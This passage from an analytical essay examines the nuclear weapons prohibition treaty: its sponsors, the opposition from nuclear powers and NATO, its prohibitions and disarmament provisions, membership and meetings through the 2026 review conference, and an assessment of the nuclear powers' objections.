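Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa sponsored the resolution. Four of them belong to nuclear-weapon-free zones, and Austria has a constitutional ban on nuclear weapons.

Mexico hosted the Nayarit conference and led the resolution that created the working group. Austria issued the pledge, and its foreign minister, Sebastian Kurz, announced the plan for a resolution to start negotiations at the United Nations in September 2016. Ireland helped define the options in 2014, when it presented a paper on behalf of a coalition that included Brazil, Mexico and South Africa. The paper compared a full convention, a short ban and a framework agreement.

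Brazil's ambassador, Antonio de Aguiar Patriota, responded to the charge that a ban would damage the NPT. He argued that countries would be "doubling up" on their promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and that elimination and verification could follow. South Africa could speak as a country that had dismantled its own nuclear weapons, and in 2013 it had read out a statement on humanitarian consequences on behalf of 80 countries. Nigeria's separate contribution is harder to trace, but having a second African sponsor was useful to the group because African countries were the largest regional bloc in favour of a ban.

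Human Rights Watch's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapons Adopted* (2017) also credits UN agencies, the Red Cross and ICAN. The Red Cross contributed medical evidence and a reputation for neutrality, though in 2011 the wider Red Cross movement had called for a binding agreement to prohibit and eliminate nuclear weapons. ICAN brought survivors to the meetings, briefed small delegations that had no arms control experts, and lobbied parliaments in countries whose governments were hesitating. It won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize. Several of the sponsoring governments had wanted disarmament long before ICAN existed, so its most distinctive contribution was probably to persuade governments that a treaty without the nuclear powers was worth having.

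### How the nuclear powers tried to stop it

France, Russia, Britain and the United States lobbied hard against the October resolution. A Russian official, Vladimir Yermakov, called a ban "catastrophic" and "treacherous". Among the nuclear-armed states, France, Russia, Britain, the United States and Israel voted against the resolution; China, India and Pakistan abstained; and North Korea voted in favour.

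On 17 October, ten days before the vote, the US mission to NATO sent allies an unofficial paper urging them to vote against negotiations, "not to merely abstain", and to stay away from any talks that followed. The mission argued that efforts to ban the weapons or to delegitimise nuclear deterrence were "fundamentally at odds" with the alliance's policies. ICAN published the paper and pointed out in *US pressured NATO states to vote no to a ban* (2016) that Washington was publicly dismissing a ban as meaningless while privately warning its allies about the military consequences.

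The contradiction is smaller than ICAN suggests. The consequences that worried American officials would follow mainly if US allies joined, because those allies host American weapons and help plan for their use. A ban joined only by countries like Austria and Mexico would disturb few of those arrangements. The paper is good evidence that American officials feared the treaty's influence on allied governments, but much weaker evidence that they expected it to constrain the United States directly.

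The pressure worked on those allies, and every NATO member except the Netherlands voted no in October. The French foreign ministry also wrote to French members of the European Parliament, asking them to oppose a motion in favour of the talks, but the Parliament passed it by a wide margin on the day of the UN vote.

American opposition continued under President Trump. When the negotiations opened in New York on 27 March 2017, his UN ambassador, Nikki Haley, protested outside the hall with envoys from Britain, France and other allies, according to Bloomberg's *Trump's UN Envoy Seeks to Derail Nuclear Ban Conference* (2017). All nine nuclear-armed states, including North Korea, boycotted the talks. Of the 29 countries then in NATO, 28 stayed out, according to the London think tank Chatham House.

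### The vote in New York

Elayne Whyte Gómez, a Costa Rican ambassador, presided over the conference. She circulated a first draft in May, and the delegates finished the text on schedule after a total of four weeks of talks. She initially announced that they had adopted the treaty by consensus, but the Netherlands asked for a recorded vote so that it could vote no, according to PassBlue's *At the UN, a New Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapons Is Adopted* (2017).

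The Dutch government took part in the talks because of its parliament. Legislators had wanted it to vote for the October resolution, while Washington wanted it to vote against, and it abstained (DutchNews.nl, *The Netherlands abstains in UN nuclear weapons vote*, 2016). Its conditions for a ban were that it be verifiable, respect the NPT and be compatible with Dutch duties in NATO. In its closing statement, the Netherlands said the treaty failed on all three counts, but it also thanked the campaigners and said the talks had created "a broad momentum for disarmament".

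Singapore abstained, although ASEAN countries had supported negotiations in Geneva. It has said that the treaty should not affect countries' rights and duties under other agreements. It may also have wanted to avoid a dispute over visiting American warships.

During the talks, the Dutch had tried to solve their NATO problem by proposing a "temporality clause", presumably meant to let an ally join before all the prohibitions fully applied to it. Most delegations thought this incompatible with a ban, and with the other 28 allies absent, the Dutch had almost no support. If those allies had attended, the sponsors could still have outvoted them but might have accepted a weaker text in the hope that some NATO members would join. Because of the boycott, the sponsors did not face that choice and could write a stricter treaty.

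## What does the prohibition treaty forbid, and how could a nuclear-armed state join?

The prohibition treaty has 20 short articles, and any country may join it, including one that still has nuclear weapons. The prohibitions apply in full to a country without such weapons as soon as it joins. The rules for dismantling an arsenal are only an outline, because the governments that have arsenals stayed away from the talks.

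### Seven prohibitions

In Article 1 of the *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, members promise that they will "never under any circumstances":

- develop, test, make, possess, stockpile or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices
- transfer them, or control over them, to anyone
- receive them, or control over them, from anyone
- use them or threaten to use them
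- assist, encourage or induce anyone, "in any way", to do something the treaty prohibits
- seek or receive such assistance
- allow anyone to station, install or deploy them on their territory.

The treaty makes no exception for self-defence or retaliation. Members without nuclear weapons had already accepted much of what it prohibits under the NPT. The ban on stationing nuclear weapons is new only for countries outside the nuclear-weapon-free zones, such as Bangladesh and Malta.

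The ban on threats has no close equivalent in most zone treaties, which seek that promise from outside powers rather than from their own members. Malta has no nuclear weapons, so this ban affects it mainly in combination with the ban on encouragement. Together, they forbid a member to encourage a nuclear-armed ally to make the threats on which nuclear deterrence depends. The treaty does not define a threat, and a nuclear power could argue that a standing policy is not a threat because it is not aimed at anyone in particular. The members evidently disagree, since their 2022 declaration condemned all nuclear threats, "explicit or implicit".

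The ban on assistance is also broader than in most zones. South Pacific members, for example, promise not to help anyone make or acquire a nuclear device, while the prohibition treaty also forbids helping anyone possess one. The treaty does not mention visiting ships and aircraft. A government that admits them can argue, as zone members do, that a visit is not stationing, but a stricter reader could answer that the government is giving assistance if it resupplies a submarine it knows to be nuclear-armed.

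### Could a NATO member join?

If Norway joined the prohibition treaty and stayed in NATO, it would have no nuclear weapons to remove, because it hosts none. The North Atlantic Treaty does not mention nuclear weapons, and Norway could keep its promise to defend its allies by conventional means. In a 2020 open letter, 56 former leaders and ministers from countries under an ally's nuclear protection argued that nothing in the prohibition treaty would stop those countries from remaining in their alliances. They added that countries that joined could never assist or encourage their allies to use, threaten to use or possess nuclear weapons.

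Some things NATO members do would clearly break that rule. If Norway joined the treaty, its pilots could not train to drop American nuclear bombs, as pilots from several other allies do, and its fighters probably could not escort the aircraft carrying those bombs.

NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, where defence ministers from every ally except France discuss nuclear policy, is the harder case. A minister could just listen, or even argue for disarmament, without obviously assisting anyone. But the group adopts its statements by consensus. In June 2026 its members reaffirmed that they would share the burdens of collective defence by investing in the forces needed for NATO's nuclear mission, according to a German translation published by IALANA (2026), an association of lawyers opposed to nuclear arms. A government that approves such a statement is encouraging its allies, in the ordinary sense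 of the word, to keep nuclear weapons. Norway would probably have to leave the group or openly dissent from its statements.

It might try to avoid this choice with an interpretative declaration. The 1997 treaty banning landmines also forbids members to "assist, encourage or induce" others, and several American allies declared on joining that taking part in joint operations with a non-member would not break this rule. Article 16 of the prohibition treaty bans reservations, so other members could object that such a declaration amounted to one, as OPANAL does in Latin America. No court would automatically settle the question. Under Article 11, members must seek to resolve disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they choose, and their regular meetings may help.

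The treaty already has members with nuclear-armed allies. The Philippines has a defence treaty with the United States, and Kazakhstan belongs to a military alliance with Russia. Kazakhstan also leases Russia a test range at Sary-Shagan, where Russia has tested equipment for its nuclear missiles. The treaty bans nuclear explosive devices but not missiles. Even so, the lease is harder to reconcile with the treaty's ban on assisting prohibited activities than the alliance is.

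### Safeguards

Under Article 3, members without nuclear weapons must keep at least the IAEA safeguards they had when the treaty took effect for them. Any that lack a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard kind under the NPT, must start negotiating one within 180 days and bring it into force within 18 months. They do not have to accept an additional protocol, which allows wider inspections. In a 2018 statement reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the five nuclear-weapon states complained that the treaty "fails to meet the highest standards of non-proliferation".

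Austria replied in 2019, on behalf of ten supporters of the treaty, that countries with stricter safeguards now have a legal duty to maintain them. This improves on the NPT, which leaves additional protocols voluntary. But a country that never had an additional protocol can join the treaty without accepting one. The negotiators probably had little choice, because Brazil, one of the treaty's sponsors, has long refused to sign an additional protocol.

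The rules are stricter for a country that gives up its own weapons. Its agreement with the IAEA must provide credible assurance that it has no undeclared nuclear material or activities anywhere on its territory, which in practice requires access similar to what an additional protocol allows.

### Two routes for a nuclear-armed state

Under Article 4, a nuclear-armed state can destroy its weapons and then join, or join and then destroy them. A state that disarms first has no deadline, because the treaty does not bind it until it joins. Once it joins, it must cooperate with an international authority that checks whether its whole programme is gone, including the factories and laboratories. This requirement applies only to states that had nuclear weapons after 7 July 2017, the day the conference adopted the treaty. South Africa had dismantled its devices long before, so it joined in 2019 on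 the same terms as a country that never had any.

A nuclear-armed state that joins the treaty before destroying its weapons has at most ten years to destroy them, a deadline that members set at their first meeting in June 2022. If the state runs into unexpected difficulties, the members may grant up to five more years. They also gave countries that host another state's weapons 90 days to have them removed.

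The table uses the example of an imaginary state with 200 warheads that deposits its ratification on 1 January 2030. It assumes that the ten years run from the day the treaty takes effect for that state, though the 2022 decision does not specify this.

| Date | What the state must do |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2030 | The treaty takes effect, 90 days after ratification. The state immediately takes all 200 warheads out of operational status. |
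| 1 May 2030 | It has declared to the UN secretary-general that it owns nuclear weapons. |
| 31 May 2030 | It has submitted a plan, with dates, for eliminating its weapons programme. |
| About 2032 | The members approve the plan at their next meeting, after the state has negotiated it with the international authority. |
| 1 April 2040 | It has destroyed the last warhead, or has until 1 April 2045 with the longest extension. |
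| 1 October 2041 | Its new safeguards agreement is in force, if it finished the whole plan in April 2040 and began talks with the IAEA that day. It then declares that it has met its obligations. |

If the state waited for approval in April 2032, it would have eight years left and would need to destroy 25 warheads a year. That is modest compared with the early 1990s, when the United States took apart more than a thousand a year. Even Russia or the United States, with roughly 5,000 warheads each, could probably meet the deadline if it wanted to. Closing or converting the factories and laboratories could take longer, and the plan would set the dates for that work. The treaty says the disarming state should pay for the destruction and the inspections.

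The first day would be much harder for a government that believes in deterrence, because it would have to disable its entire arsenal while its rivals kept theirs ready. The treaty has no equivalent of the default conditions in the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which let a state wait until others had joined. Rivals could, however, agree among themselves to ratify on the same day. A nuclear-armed state would therefore probably prefer to disarm in step with its rivals and then join.

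That order puts everyone else at a disadvantage, because inspectors would arrive after the weapons were gone. They would have to work out from records and stocks of uranium and plutonium whether the state had made more than it admitted. The IAEA did this in South Africa, which had completed six devices and whose government cooperated. It would be far harder in a country that had produced weapons for seventy years.

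Any member can leave the treaty if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk, but it must give twelve months' notice. If it is at war when the notice expires, it stays bound until the war ends. A state that is still disarming could also leave this way. If the imaginary state gave notice in April 2034, after destroying 25 warheads a year for two years, it could leave in April 2035 with 125 still in storage. The wartime rule is meant to stop a government from leaving when it is most tempted to, but a government at war is also most likely to ignore the rule.

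### Who would check?

Article 4 leaves the treaty's members to designate one or more authorities to negotiate a disarmament plan and verify it. NATO objected in December 2020 that the treaty "lacks any rigorous or clear mechanisms for verification". The 1993 convention on chemical weapons, by comparison, established its own inspectorate and included a long annex of procedures.

Supporters can answer that nobody could have written such an annex for nuclear weapons in 2017. Inspectors need to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning how to build one, and the methods depend on what the owner is willing to show them. Britain and Norway spent several years testing such methods on a mock weapon. No nuclear-armed state came to the treaty talks, so the negotiators had no arsenal to write rules for and nobody who could say which rules would work. They left a framework that members can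 fill in later through decisions at their meetings or additional protocols. If a nuclear-armed state joined before the members had named an authority, the UN secretary-general would have to call an extraordinary meeting to decide what to do.

NATO's description of the treaty is accurate, since the treaty could not verify anyone's disarmament today. It is less persuasive as a reason for a nuclear power to stay out, because a state that wanted to join would help negotiate its own inspections. The missing authority could still cause trouble, because the extraordinary meeting has no deadline for a decision and the disarming state's ten years might already be running.

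At their first meeting, the members said they did not yet have to name an authority, but they set up a working group on the subject. They also created a Scientific Advisory Group of up to 15 experts to report on nuclear risks and advise on carrying out the treaty. In March 2025 the Philippines joined Malaysia as co-chair of the working group, whose mandate still referred to the "future designation" of an authority. Governments pressed for progress on verification when the treaty's first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026). Nothing suggests that the members named an authority there.

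### Victims and contaminated land

The treaty is the first on nuclear weapons to require its members to help people harmed by them. Article 6 obliges each member to provide medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support to victims of nuclear use or testing under its jurisdiction. Each member must also take steps to clean up contaminated land. Kazakhstan must therefore help people harmed by Soviet tests, and Kiribati must help those harmed by British and American ones.

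The governments of the countries where others tested control the land and run the hospitals, and earlier treaties on landmines and cluster munitions divided the work in much the same way, though giving these countries the duty may seem unfair. Article 7 spreads some of the burden by obliging every member "in a position to do so" to help, although it sets no amounts. It also makes any member that has used or tested nuclear weapons responsible for assisting the members it affected. None of the countries that carried out the tests has joined, so this clause binds none of them, and France owes its Polynesian victims nothing under it. The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 devices, has not joined either.

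Members began discussing a trust fund in 2022. Kazakhstan and Kiribati led the talks, and in April 2024 they surveyed governments, campaigners, academics and affected communities about how the fund should work, according to their report (United Nations, 2025). In March 2025 the members said they aimed to establish the fund at the review conference, "if feasible". UNIDIR's *Steps Towards a Voluntary Trust Fund for the TPNW* then examined existing funds as possible models, including one that supports the Arms Trade Treaty and one for tsunami and disaster preparedness in Asia and the Pacific. *Designing a Trust Fund to Maximize the Humanitarian Impact of the TPNW* (2025), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, presents the fund as one of several tools, alongside national plans and assessments of what victims need.

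### Members and meetings

The treaty needed 50 ratifications to enter into force. Honduras supplied the 50th on 24 October 2020, and the treaty took effect 90 days later, on 22 January 2021. In March 2026, it had 74 parties, and another 25 countries had signed but not ratified it. Brazil, which helped sponsor the negotiations and signed on the first day, still had not ratified. When the review conference opened, allAfrica reported 75 parties and 26 further signatories, a total of 101 countries.

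| Meeting | Date and place | Parties | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| First meeting of parties | 21–23 June 2022, Vienna | 65 | Disarmament deadlines, a 50-point action plan and the Scientific Advisory Group |
| Second meeting | 27 November–1 December 2023, New York | 69 | Voluntary reports on help for victims, and a project led by Austria to challenge nuclear deterrence |
| Third meeting | 3–7 March 2025, New York | 73 | Preparations for the review conference and the trust fund |
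| First review conference | 30 November–4 December 2026, New York | 75 | A declaration and nine decisions |

Since the first meeting, only about two countries a year have become parties. The total is still well below the 122 that voted for the treaty in 2017.

Xolisa Mabhongo, a South African ambassador, presided over the review conference, which adopted its declaration and all nine decisions by consensus, Arete News reported. Consensus was easier to reach there than at the NPT conference, which had failed to agree on anything earlier in the year, because no member of the prohibition treaty has nuclear weapons to defend.

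*1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* reports that the parties rejected nuclear deterrence in the declaration and promised "concrete action and dialogue" with countries both inside and outside the treaty. In *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ*, the Japanese campaigner Kawasaki (2026) adds that they expressed alarm at plans to deploy new types of nuclear weapons and at talk that makes proliferation seem normal. Kawasaki also saw progress on recruiting members, helping victims and verifying disarmament.

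The parties called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control as militaries adopt artificial intelligence, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). In 2025, they had also demanded that these states maintain human control until the weapons are eliminated.

The conference agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims but postponed the trust fund. Even without the fund, the mechanism could match what affected countries need with what other members offer, as the 2022 action plan had asked, and a donor could pay for a clinic or a soil survey directly. But Kazakhstan and Kiribati would have to find a willing donor each time. The fund was probably delayed partly because it might have opened with very little money, since few of the treaty's members are rich and the countries that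 carried out the tests are all outside it. The next review conference is due in 2032 unless the members choose another date, but they could create the fund at a regular meeting before then.

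## Why do nuclear powers and their allies reject the ban, and do their reasons hold?

On 7 July 2017, the day the UN conference adopted the prohibition treaty, the United States, Britain and France announced that they would never join it. NATO rejected it that September, and in October 2018 Russia and China joined the three Western powers in a joint statement opposing it. Between them, these governments argue that nuclear deterrence keeps the peace, that the ban weakens the NPT, that it puts more pressure on Western democracies than on their rivals, and that it will not eliminate any nuclear weapons. The argument about rivals is the most serious for a government deciding whether to join now, and the argument about the NPT is the weakest.

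### Has deterrence kept the peace?

In their 2017 statement, quoted in TASS's *UK, US, France not to sign nuclear weapons ban treaty*, the three Western powers said that joining was incompatible with nuclear deterrence, which they called "essential" to more than 70 years of peace in Europe and North Asia. They also complained that the ban disregarded threats such as North Korea, according to AFP's *US, Britain, France say nuclear ban treaty 'disregards realities'* (2017). Their case depends on three assumptions:

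- Fear of nuclear weapons, more than anything else, has prevented a major war since 1945.
- It will keep doing so, at a risk worth running.
- Nothing else available today would protect these countries as well.

The claim about North Asia is wrong as it stands. The Korean War began in 1950 and killed more than a million people, and China, which had no nuclear weapons, sent its army to fight the nuclear-armed United States. Countries have attacked nuclear powers since then too, as Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973. Defenders of deterrence reply that nuclear weapons protect a country's survival, not every piece of land it holds. That is reasonable, but it is a much narrower claim than saying the weapons keep the peace.

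The claim that nuclear deterrence kept the peace fits Europe better. The United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other despite crises over Berlin and Cuba, and fear of nuclear war clearly made their leaders more cautious. But memories of two world wars, the large American army in Europe and growing trade between European countries may also have helped prevent war. Nobody can rerun the Cold War without nuclear weapons, so the evidence better supports saying that they probably helped than that they were essential.

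The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is also compatible with deterrence being either very safe or quite dangerous. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% every year, the world would still have about a 49% chance of getting through 70 years without one, but only about a 24% chance of getting through 140 years.

Supporters of the ban focus on what would happen if deterrence failed. Kati Juva, a Finnish neurologist speaking for International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), told the treaty's review conference on 3 December 2026 that a war using a fraction of today's weapons could leave more than 95% of Finns without adequate nutrition within two years (IPPNW, 2026). Like other famine estimates, this one depends on disputed figures for soot. A new UN scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war may narrow the range of estimates, but it cannot settle how likely such a war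 is.

The nuclear powers also say that a ban ignores the security conditions that make deterrence necessary. The *P5 Joint Statement on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* of October 2018, issued by all five powers, recommended "a gradual process that takes into account the international security environment". It called this approach "proven", and the approach had produced results, as the world's stockpile had fallen from around 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to under 15,000. But Britain published the statement four days after President Trump announced that the United States would leave the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The last limits on American and Russian strategic weapons have since lapsed too.

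Article VI of the NPT, as reprinted by SIPRI, requires good-faith negotiations on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament, and it does not make those talks wait for better conditions. At a preparatory meeting in 2024, according to a United Nations summary record, one delegation argued that members could not use political and security factors as a pretext for disregarding their commitments. The text supports that argument, but the nuclear powers can fairly say that they cannot disarm by treaty with a rival that refuses to negotiate. However, they alone decide when conditions are good enough, and their own weapons programmes are a large part of those conditions.

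Deterrence is therefore a serious reason for a nuclear power not to disarm alone. But it is a weak justification for the three Western powers' 2017 promise never to join the ban, because they also say they want a world without nuclear weapons. They may expect to achieve that through a different treaty, but they have not proposed one.

### Does the ban weaken the NPT?

In 2018 the five powers said that the ban "contradicts, and risks undermining, the NPT". Two treaties contradict each other in law if a country cannot obey both. A country without nuclear weapons can easily obey these two, since the ban repeats its NPT promise not to acquire the weapons and adds others. The treaties come closest to conflicting over Article V of the NPT, in which members agree to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. The ban forbids such explosions, but governments have long treated Article V as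 obsolete.

Critics point to Article 18 of the prohibition treaty, which protects members' duties under other agreements only if those duties are consistent with the ban. If the ban and the NPT conflicted, the ban would therefore come first for its members. This could matter a great deal to a NATO ally with duties in nuclear planning. It matters much less for the NPT, because it is hard to name a current NPT duty that a member of the ban would have to break. The German parliament's research service concluded in 2021 that the two treaties do not legally conflict, although the German government opposes the ban.

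A nuclear power might argue that the NPT allows it to have nuclear weapons and the ban does not. But the NPT also requires the five nuclear powers it recognizes to negotiate disarmament. The first draft of the 2026 review conference's final document stated that extending the NPT indefinitely did not mean the five could keep their weapons indefinitely. The last draft omitted that statement, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

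The political version of the objection is that the ban offers a rival standard to the NPT. A government might leave the NPT, stay in the ban and claim to be a respectable non-nuclear country, with weaker inspections. No member of the ban has tried this, and leaving the NPT would not release a government from inspections, because the ban's own rule on safeguards would still bind it. Verónica García Gutiérrez of Costa Rica told a United Nations committee in 2018 that the ban strengthens non-proliferation by helping to stigmatise the weapons.

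Sweden and Switzerland voted for the treaty in 2017 and then commissioned official reviews of it. Both reviews, cited by Chatham House (2021), advised against joining, partly because membership could harm defence cooperation with nuclear-armed partners. That is a legitimate concern, but it is more about relations with NATO than the strength of the NPT.

### Was the ban to blame for the failed NPT conferences?

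The five powers also complained in 2018 that the ban was "creating divisions" that could make disarmament harder. NPT review conferences are the obvious place to look for such damage, since they work by consensus and the last three have failed. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes each failure to a deadlock over a single regional issue.

| Conference | Main obstacle | Status of the ban |
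|---|---|---|
| 2015 | The United States, Britain and Canada rejected a plan for a conference on a Middle East zone | Not yet negotiated |
| 2022 | Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied at Zaporizhzhia | In force, and mentioned in the draft |
| 2026 | The United States and Iran disagreed about a paragraph on Iran | In force, and mentioned in the draft |

The 2026 NPT Review Conference ended in New York on 22 May after four weeks. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, had circulated a draft unusually early and cut it from 13 pages to eight by removing disputed passages. The last version contained a sentence that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran rejected this and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear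 facilities, according to diplomats quoted in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). Viet decided not to submit the text to the conference, so neither country had to block it in public.

The ban was not the cause, since the American delegate said the United States had been prepared to accept the last draft, which still referred to the prohibition treaty. Inter Press Service noted that these references were few and did not discuss what the treaty requires, which probably made them easier to accept.

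The conference did show how wide the disagreement about disarmament had become. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. By the end, the draft no longer mentioned no-first-use policies or a successor to the expired American-Russian treaty. Viet also removed a paragraph on nuclear sharing, the practice of basing American bombs in allied countries. Western European governments had defended this practice as compatible with the NPT. Elbahtimy (2026) writes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that many of the NPT's traditional supporters had become indifferent to whether the weakened text passed.

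That frustration is much older than the ban and helped to produce it. Without the ban, the same governments would have had the same complaints in 2026, and Iran and the United States would still have disagreed. DW's *NATO dismisses new anti-nuclear UN treaty as risky* (2020) reports that NATO has called the NPT the "only credible path" to nuclear disarmament. That claim would be more persuasive if the nuclear powers were making progress toward disarmament under the NPT.

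### Does the ban favour Russia and China?

Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary general, argued in November 2020 that it was dangerous for the alliance to give up its deterrent without guarantees that others would follow. He said that a world where "Russia, China, North Korea and others" had nuclear weapons and NATO did not was "not a safer world", according to Space War. The argument is that a treaty that works through public opinion might disarm only one side, because campaigners can lobby parliaments, win elections and embarrass ministers in Germany or Norway but not in Russia or North Korea.

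The treaty's rules are the same for everyone, and Russia and China have opposed it alongside the West. In 2018 they joined in asking countries considering the ban to "reflect seriously on its implications for international peace and security", almost the same words NATO had used a year earlier in a statement quoted by Chatham House. Russia and China would have had little reason to sign the 2018 statement if they had expected the ban to weaken only their rivals, though they may also have wanted to protect their own position.

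Of the five, China speaks most favourably of a ban in public. It abstained on the 2016 resolution that started the talks, while Russia and the Western powers voted against. *Japan to Skip Nuclear Ban Treaty Review* (Asagiri, 2026), citing ICAN, reports that at a summit with Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping said nuclear weapons "must be completely banned and thoroughly destroyed". Xi had used similar words in Geneva in 2017. But China is enlarging its arsenal, and at the 2026 NPT conference its delegate said it had "no interest" in the arms control talks proposed by the United States. China argues that the United States and Russia, which own about 86% of the world's warheads, should cut first. Russia has been less accommodating even in its language, and at the same conference it objected to the phrase "total elimination", according to InDepthNews.

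Public pressure is nonetheless uneven. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor found in 2020 that the policies of 42 states conflicted with the treaty, and more of these states were in Europe than in any other region. This is largely because the United States has many allies that help with its nuclear mission, while Russia has few. If every umbrella state joined and obeyed the ban, the United States would lose bases, pilots and political support in Europe, and Russia would lose little besides its deployment in Belarus.

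Russia's war against Ukraine has made this argument much more persuasive to European governments. When the invasion began in February 2022, Putin warned other countries not to interfere, and three days later he raised the alert level of Russia's nuclear forces. Western governments sent Ukraine weapons but not troops, partly because they feared nuclear war. Many Europeans concluded that countries without nuclear protection are easier to attack, while supporters of the ban concluded that nuclear weapons had helped the aggressor by keeping others out of the war.

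Both conclusions are plausible, but each weakens the position of the people who hold it. If Russian threats kept NATO's armies out of the war, deterrence works at least some of the time, and the ban's members are wrong to call it simply a fallacy. But in that case deterrence helped the country that started the war, so it is also misleading to say that deterrence keeps the peace. Russia's arsenal also did not stop Ukraine from sending troops into the Russian region of Kursk in 2024.

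Stoltenberg's argument is strong against Britain or France joining the ban alone, because the treaty would require them to disable their nuclear weapons at once while Russia kept its own. It is weaker against Norway joining, because Norway has no nuclear weapons to give up and could still rely on its allies' conventional forces. It is weaker still as a reason not to attend a meeting on the treaty.

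### Can it change anything without them?

The five powers said in 2018 that the ban "will not result in the elimination of a single weapon", and NATO repeated the prediction in 2020. It has been correct so far. No nuclear-armed state has joined, and none has said it plans to.

However, the prediction is an odd objection because the governments making it also decide whether it comes true. In a 2017 statement quoted by NDTV, the three Western powers said the treaty would bring "no change in the legal obligations on our countries". That was accurate, but because they refused to sign. In a separate statement, the UK government also denied that the ban could create customary law, the unwritten rules that can bind countries outside a treaty.

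This view is also hard to reconcile with the one about asymmetry, because a treaty that can change nothing cannot weaken NATO. The two are consistent only if the ban might influence Western allies while leaving every arsenal in place, and American officials do seem to have feared this when they told those allies to vote against negotiations in 2016.

In October 2020, as the treaty neared the 50 ratifications it needed to take effect, the Trump administration wrote to countries that had joined, telling them they had made "a strategic error" and should rescind their ratifications. The letter, which the Associated Press obtained and Euronews (2020) described, called the treaty "dangerous" to the NPT and claimed that all five nuclear-weapon states and America's NATO allies were united against it. No government withdrew, and the treaty reached 50 ratifications within days.

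The United States had more influence over countries that wanted its military help. In 2017 its defence secretary, James Mattis, reportedly warned Sweden that signing the treaty could harm defence cooperation between the two countries. Sweden decided in 2019 not to sign the treaty as it stood, and joined NATO in 2024. Sweden's own official review had reached a similar view of the military consequences, so the warning may only have confirmed what Swedish officials already thought.

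### Allies with divided publics

Unlike the nuclear powers, umbrella states have no weapons of their own to destroy, but joining the treaty would mean giving up their part in an ally's nuclear planning, and perhaps some of that ally's protection. Their governments have consistently refused to join. They have found it harder to decide whether to attend the treaty's meetings as observers. Observers can speak and submit papers but cannot vote, and attending does not bind them to the treaty's prohibitions.

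Of the allies, the Netherlands has been divided over the ban the longest. Parliament pushed the government into the 2017 negotiations and later asked it to observe the first meeting of parties in 2022. The government attended that meeting but not the one in 2023. American nuclear bombs are widely believed to be stored at the Volkel air base, so joining the treaty would require the country to have them removed and stop training its pilots to use them.

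Germany, which also hosts American nuclear bombs, took a similar middle course. The coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats that took office in 2021 promised to observe the treaty's meetings. It observed those in 2022 and 2023 but ruled out joining the treaty. It stayed away in March 2025, in its last weeks in office. By then, Russia's war in Ukraine had made it harder to defend even symbolic distance from NATO's nuclear policy.

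Norway's retreat is more striking because it hosts no nuclear weapons and held the first conference on their humanitarian impact. It observed the treaty's meetings in 2022 and 2023, but said in 2023 that attending was not a step towards signing and that it fully supported NATO's deterrent. It then skipped the 2025 meeting. Teige (2026), in *Norway Skips UN Nuclear Ban Talks*, reports that campaigners saw no Norwegian delegation when the review conference opened on 30 November 2026. In October, the foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, had told parliament that there was value in being present where countries discuss disarmament. He attributed the 2025 absence to the heightened threat and the need for unity in NATO.

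Eide's reasons explain why Norway will not join the treaty, but they are less convincing as reasons not to observe its meetings, because Norway attended in 2023 and defended deterrence in its speech there. Staying away probably reassures allies slightly more than giving such a speech, and Norway has valued that reassurance more since 2022. ICAN points out that the ban has popular support in several NATO countries, but this has not decided any of their governments' policies.

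Japan has never observed a meeting of the treaty's members, although it is the only country to have suffered nuclear attacks in war. Mabhongo, the review conference's president, had stressed that Japan's participation was important. On 24 November 2026 the foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, announced that Japan would not attend and said the involvement of nuclear-armed countries was essential, according to News On Japan's *Japan Declines to Attend Nuclear Disarmament Conference as Observer*. Their absence is a fair reason to expect little disarmament from the treaty soon. But Japan also presents itself as a bridge between countries with and without nuclear weapons, and that role would be easier to fill if it attended as an observer.

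Japan's government is probably most concerned about China, North Korea, and any sign of doubt about American protection. Asagiri reports that the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, is considering an emergency exception to Japan's long-standing principle of not allowing nuclear weapons into the country. The exception would allow Japan to admit American ships carrying nuclear weapons in a crisis.

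## How could a rule bind a state that never accepted it?

The nuclear powers are right that a treaty they never signed does not bind them, but a rule can affect a state that has not accepted it in other ways. The rule can become general international law, or breaking it can become shameful. Countries that accept the rule can withhold something the state needs, and people within the state's own political system can press their government to follow it.

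| Mechanism | What it needs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Customary law | Countries generally follow the rule and regard it as law, including those that have the weapons | The countries with the weapons openly reject the rule and act accordingly |
| Stigma | Leaders want to look respectable, or come to think the act is wrong | Leaders break the rule once that becomes useful, and their reputation hardly suffers |
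| Practical denial | Members control territory, money or supplies that the outsider cannot easily replace | The outsider finds a substitute, or members let it carry on |
| Domestic politics | Independent courts, a strong legislature and voters who care | The government gets around the courts and legislature, and voters do not mind |

### Customary law and the persistent objector

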